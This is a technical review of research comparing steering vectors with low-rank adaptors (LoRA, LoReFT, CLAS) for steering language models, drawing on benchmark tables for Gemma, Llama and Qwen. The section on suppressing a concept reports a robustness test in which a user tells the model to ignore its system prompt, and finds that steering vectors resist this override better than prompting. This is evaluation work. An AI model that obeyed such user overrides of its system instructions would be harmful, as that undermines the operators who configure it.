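| Adaptor | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
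| Vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

LoReFT looks like the best choice from the second column alone, but the vector does from the last. The vector already beats both low-rank adaptors on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, so the reversal starts before Gemma 3.

The layer numbers in the table apply only to the vector. For each Gemma 2 model, LoRA and LoReFT edited the same four layers in both columns, and only the list of concepts changed. Their scores and prompting's hardly changed between the two lists, so the lists must be about equally difficult. But the vector's score fell from 0.756 to 0.606 on the smaller model and from 0.892 to 0.624 on the larger one. The later layer is the likely cause, which would mean that much of LoReFT's lead in the second column comes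 from a poor choice of layer for the vector.

### Why the low-rank adaptors fell behind on Gemma 3

Limited tuning is the best explanation for LoReFT's collapse on the 27B model. Its score was 0.436 with the RePS loss but 0.129 with the language modelling loss, while the scores for the vector and for LoRA each differed by no more than 0.05 between the two losses. LoReFT's much larger gap suggests that its training had not converged.

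LoRA had a proper hyperparameter search but may still not have reached its best performance. With RePS, the search selected a learning rate of 0.04 on the 12B model and 0.001 on the 27B model. Since 0.001 was the lowest value in the reduced grid, a lower one might have worked better. The vectors also had two advantages. Their search covered seven layers, while LoRA and LoReFT used four fixed layers. They were also trained with strengths ten times larger than on Gemma 2, while the low-rank adaptors kept their old range.

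LoReFT may have scored lower partly because it edited only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt, whereas the vector and LoRA acted on every token. The influence of ten edited positions may fade over a long answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a written instruction also acts only through the prompt, and it scored highest. LoReFT also did reasonably well on Gemma 2 9B with the same positions, and LoRA fell behind the vector even though both acted on every token.

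Longer outputs alone don't explain the ranking either, because all the methods had the same limit, 128 tokens for Gemma 2 and 768 for Gemma 3. The researchers chose 768 because prompted models scored highest on average at that length, which may slightly favour prompting. Scores generally rose with the length limit, so the higher limit probably explains part of the jump from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 tests also used better-matched training instructions and 100 concepts instead of 500. These differences make it unsafe to compare scores across the two models, while comparing methods on the same model is fairer.

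The remaining possible explanation is a shortage of training data. Every model had 72 training pairs per concept. A rank-4 LoReFT edit in four layers has about 74,000 parameters on Gemma 2 2B and 172,000 on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 2,304 and 5,376 for a vector. The low-rank adaptors therefore had more parameters to fit with the same data, and the paper suggests that larger and better training sets could help. But 72 pairs were enough for LoReFT to do well on the smallest model, so scarce data is at most a contributing cause.

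### One vector or one in every layer

A fairer comparison would also apply the vectors at several layers. *Steer Like the LLM* did this with the AxBench concepts for layer 20. The table shows its results alongside those of the RePS-trained adaptors. "Matched" means training made the steered activations resemble those of a prompted model.

| Adaptor | Layers edited | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
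| Vector, RePS | 1 | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA, RePS | 4 | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 4 | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| Vectors, language modelling | all | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Vectors, matched | all | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, matched | all | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | none | 0.731 | 1.075 |

LoReFT's advantage on the small model almost disappears when the comparison uses one vector in every layer. With the language-modelling loss, LoReFT scored 0.790 and the vectors scored 0.792. On the 9B model, the training target mattered more than the form of the edit. Training the vectors to match a prompted model's activations raised their score from 0.757 to 1.053. PSR, the rank-1 edit that calculates a strength for each token, scored less than 0.1 higher than vectors trained this way on both models.

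PSR did better than prompting because its answers showed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant to the question. This agrees with the larger test by Yang and colleagues, in which no activation-steering method beat the better prompting baseline on both effect and side effects.

Testing every concept at one fixed layer can also make a single vector look worse than it is. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a poor result in such a test may come from a bad search rather than a bad vector. They steered 20 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, searching over every layer and nine strengths with up to 50 trials. The best layer differed from concept to concept.

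A measurement that needs no steering can shorten their search. At each layer, they measured how similar the activation differences at the last prompt token were in direction. Searching only the 15 layers with the most similar differences cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The final score hardly changed on average, but it clearly fell in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

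Some concepts remained difficult to steer even after a good search. To predict which ones, Robertson and colleagues divided the average cosine similarity between directions for different prompts about the same question by the average across all prompts. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 2, which means that the useful direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher ratios had lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46. An input-dependent edit should help most with those concepts, but the correlation is too moderate to predict whether it would help with a single attribute.

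### Suppressing a concept

AxBench normally tests how well a method adds a concept to a response. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* also tested its vectors on removing a concept the user had asked for. The score still combines concept, relevance and fluency, but a response gets full concept marks when the concept is absent. On Gemma 3 27B, an instruction to avoid the concept scored 1.258, compared with 1.031 for the RePS vector.

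The order changed in a second test, where the system prompt ruled out features such as emojis or a particular language and the user told the model to ignore that instruction. On Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 0.734 and the system prompt 0.275. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message lowered its score to 0.135. On the 12B model, the corresponding scores were 0.870, 0.427 and 0.171.

Vectors probably resisted these attacks because they aren't instructions that a user can tell the model to ignore. They worked less well for features that run through the whole text, such as the past tense. The experiments used only vectors, so they don't show whether LoRA or LoReFT resists such attacks equally well.

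### Ten examples per task

Hsu and colleagues got a different ranking when they gave each method only ten example completions per task. They used rank 1 throughout and edited every token in every layer. CLAS takes its direction from a probe and learns the strength, while LoRA and ReFT (the DiReFT variant) learn both from the completions. The table shows average accuracy over ten tasks.

| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
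| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |

The low-rank adaptors mostly beat the fixed vector here, the opposite of the Gemma 3 result, but the vectors weren't comparable. The RePS tests used a vector trained to produce the desired text. The vector here came from a probe, a poor source of steering vectors in AxBench, and only its strength was tuned. The tasks also differ, since mathematics and translation, unlike mentioning gambling in every answer, need changes that vary from word to word.

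CLAS's lead over LoRA on Qwen comes largely from one task, overblown vocabulary, where CLAS scored 89 and LoRA scored 32. Its average lead on the other nine tasks is only 2 points. CLAS had extra help with vocabulary because its probe had already learned the direction from 200 labelled prompts. Similarly, ReFT's lead on the smallest Llama model comes mainly from translation, where ReFT scored 66 and CLAS scored 8. Because CLAS fixes its direction in advance, its performance depends on how good a direction the probe finds.

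Prompting remained competitive on Qwen, where a prompt that stated the task averaged 86.8 across the individual tasks, about the same as CLAS. On Llama 3.2 1B, which followed instructions less reliably, the prompt averaged 55.9 and all three trained adaptors did better.

More data helped the low-rank adaptors catch up with CLAS. With 100 completions on Qwen, CLAS averaged 88.6, ReFT 87.9 and LoRA 87.7. On the two smallest Llama models, both adaptors overtook CLAS. Compared with ten completions, LoRA gained 16 points on Qwen and ReFT 18. The 100-completion averages include an eleventh task on which both adaptors had scored almost zero with ten completions, but that task can account for at most 9 points of any gain. Going from 100 to 450 completions brought no further improvement on average, and LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.2 to 82.1, perhaps because the training settings stayed the same.

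CLAS varies steering strength by both layer and token, and varying it by layer alone did not match CLAS's results on Qwen. Hsu and colleagues trained a fixed strength for each layer on the same completions, which averaged 54.3 over the 11 tasks, compared with 86.5 for CLAS.

Yet *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* tried learning a steering strength for each token and found an insignificant gain. The tasks probably explain the difference, because the AxBench concepts it tested resemble the sentiment and style tasks, where CLAS had little or no advantage over a fixed strength.

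### Raising the rank

Hsu and colleagues repeated the ten-task comparison with higher ranks.

| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 | ReFT, rank 1 | ReFT, rank 4 | ReFT, rank 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.9 | 81.6 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 76.4 | 83.3 | 73.7 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
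| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.4 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 55.6 | 56.8 |

Raising the rank to 4 improved LoRA's scores by 3.7 to 5.5 points on three of the four models, but nearly all of that gain disappeared at rank 8. For ReFT, rank 4 improved the score only on Qwen and lowered it by 18 points on the largest model. Repeated runs of the rank-1 adaptors varied by less than 2 points, so the large drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

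The learning rate also differed, at 0.003 for rank 1 and 0.001 for the higher ranks, which needed a lower rate. The table therefore compares ranks after only one rough adjustment to the learning rate. A full search at each rank, or more than ten completions, might give a different result.

### Interference with other tasks

Interference depended more on the target than on the adaptor. Hsu and colleagues steered each model towards step-by-step mathematics or towards refusing toxic requests, then tested it on all 11 tasks with prompts that stated the task. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over all the tasks, including the target.

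| Target and model | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | −1.6 | +1.3 | −4.7 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B | −14.3 | −5.6 | −5.1 | −10.8 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | −13.5 | −6.6 | −2.7 | −7.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B | −2.7 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | −1.6 | −11.8 | −15.4 | −14.5 |
| Refusal, Llama 3.1 70B | −8.0 | −30.5 | −34.0 | −55.1 |
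| Refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | −12.2 | −7.8 | −21.7 | −22.2 |
| Refusal, Llama 3.2 1B | +0.1 | −3.6 | −7.5 | −17.6 |

When the target was mathematics, LoRA interfered least on average, but when the target was refusal, the fixed vector interfered far less on three models. Some of the losses from refusal training are desirable, since a model that refuses toxic requests may rightly decline to summarise adult material. Others are simply harmful. The LoRA refusal adaptor lowered Qwen's score on rewriting text with positive sentiment by 62 points, while the fixed vector lowered it by 3.

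A general test could have missed this, because the same LoRA adaptor lowered Qwen's score on ordinary instructions by only 6 points. Hsu and colleagues conclude that narrow tests are essential for finding interference.

With refusal as the target, ReFT's average loss on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22.2 points at rank 1 to 5.8 at rank 8, and it also fell on the other three models. The lower learning rate may explain this, because it would have kept the edits smaller. With mathematics as the target, higher rank reduced ReFT's interference on two models and increased it on the other two.

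### Whether trained directions detect the concept

Low-rank adaptors write along only a few directions, so researchers often call them interpretable. In the detection test mentioned earlier, Hsu and colleagues took the dot product of each prompt's last activation with a direction, then trained a simple classifier on that single number. The table shows accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B over the 11 tasks.

| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer for each task |
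| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 96.1 | 98.9 |
| LoRA | 70.6 | 94.9 |
| ReFT | 68.9 | 94.6 |
| Random | 66.4 | 92.4 |

LoRA and ReFT score much higher in the best-layer column only because almost any direction does well there. Even a random direction reaches 92.4%. Prompts with and without a concept can differ in many ways, so most directions capture some of the difference, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results raises every score.

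The test favours the probes, which were trained on labelled prompts of the same kind. LoRA and ReFT were trained only on completions, and their training prompts deliberately didn't mention the task. The test also used the direction each adaptor writes to as its detector. In a rank-1 LoRA, a different vector reads the activation and determines how much to write, and that vector would be the more natural detector.

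AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, shows that training for steering can produce good detectors. In its detection test, ReFT-r1 had an average AUC of 0.938, not significantly different from the difference in means at 0.942 or the linear probe at 0.940. The plain trained vector reached 0.912, although it wasn't trained for detection and it steered worst of all. These tests measured detection of concepts in full responses and used many more training examples than Hsu and colleagues did, so the results don't directly contradict theirs.

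Another reason for caution is that quite different directions can evidently steer towards the same result, so a direction that steers well need not be the model's own representation of the concept. In the CLAS experiments, all the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. Yet the average cosine similarity between a task's probe and LoRA directions, ignoring sign, was between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The LoRA and ReFT directions were at most slightly closer to each other, with averages up to 0.14.

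A rank-1 adaptor is easy to inspect in that its formula is short and an engineer can measure how much it adds at each token. Calling its direction "the sentiment direction" is a stronger claim, which requires testing whether the direction detects sentiment in new text, with a random direction as the control and ideally at several layers.

### Choosing the output language

A plain vector steers output language almost as well as a learned edit. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer in the wrong language. They averaged activations over the same sentences in each of many languages, then subtracted the average across languages from each language's average. Because the sentences have the same content, the resulting vector mostly represents the language itself. To switch languages, they added the target language's vector and subtracted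 the vector for the prompt's language.

The second method adds a low-rank edit on top of the vector. The edit takes the activation and the two language vectors as inputs, and was trained on 4,400 prompt-response pairs in 18 languages. The test prompts named the desired language, and a correct answer counted only if it was in that language.

| Model and steering | Right language, English prompts (%) | Right language, varied prompt languages (%) | Correct answers, varied prompt languages (%) |
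| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 91.0 | 33.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vector | 97.9 | 93.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vector and learned edit | 97.0 | 91.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 92.3 | 58.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, vector | 95.2 | 88.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, vector and learned edit | 97.0 | 90.9 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 81.8 | 35.7 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, vector | 94.5 | 76.1 | 27.4 |
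| Gemma 2 2B, vector and learned edit | 96.6 | 83.0 | 29.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the vector. The learned edit added at most 7 points to the rate of answering in the right language, and on Llama it was slightly worse than the vector alone. This makes sense if switching from French to German requires much the same shift for every sentence. Fixed vectors did far worse in Hsu and colleagues' translation task, but the prompt there didn't mention translation, so the vector had to convey the task as well as the language.

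On Llama, the learned edit raised the share of correct answers from 25.4% to 40.6% without improving the choice of language. The training data consisted of good answers to general instructions, so at least part of the gain may come from better answering rather than language steering.

The gain in accuracy didn't always extend to languages missing from the training data. For Turkish, accuracy rose from 21.3% to 35.6% on Llama but fell from 35.6% to 24.5% on Gemma. For Basque, it rose from 13.7% to 23.9% on Llama but fell from 15.2% to 7.6% on Gemma. The plain vector has an advantage for such languages because adding one takes only parallel sentences and no training. Sterz and colleagues used a collection of parallel sentences covering 200 languages.

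### Which models the comparisons cover

The models in these six papers come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and Mistral families. Gemma 3, from 2025, is the newest. The largest models have 70 billion parameters, and only the CLAS experiments compared LoRA, ReFT and a steering vector at that size. AxBench and the RePS tests used only Gemma models.

In the study of styles by Kunda and colleagues, merged LoRA adaptors did about twice as well as the best vectors on the newer Gemma 4 E2B, but those vectors were only approximations of the adaptors. Choosing by the ranking on Gemma 2 2B would have given the wrong adaptor for Gemma 3 27B, so an engineer using a current model should rerun the comparison on that model.
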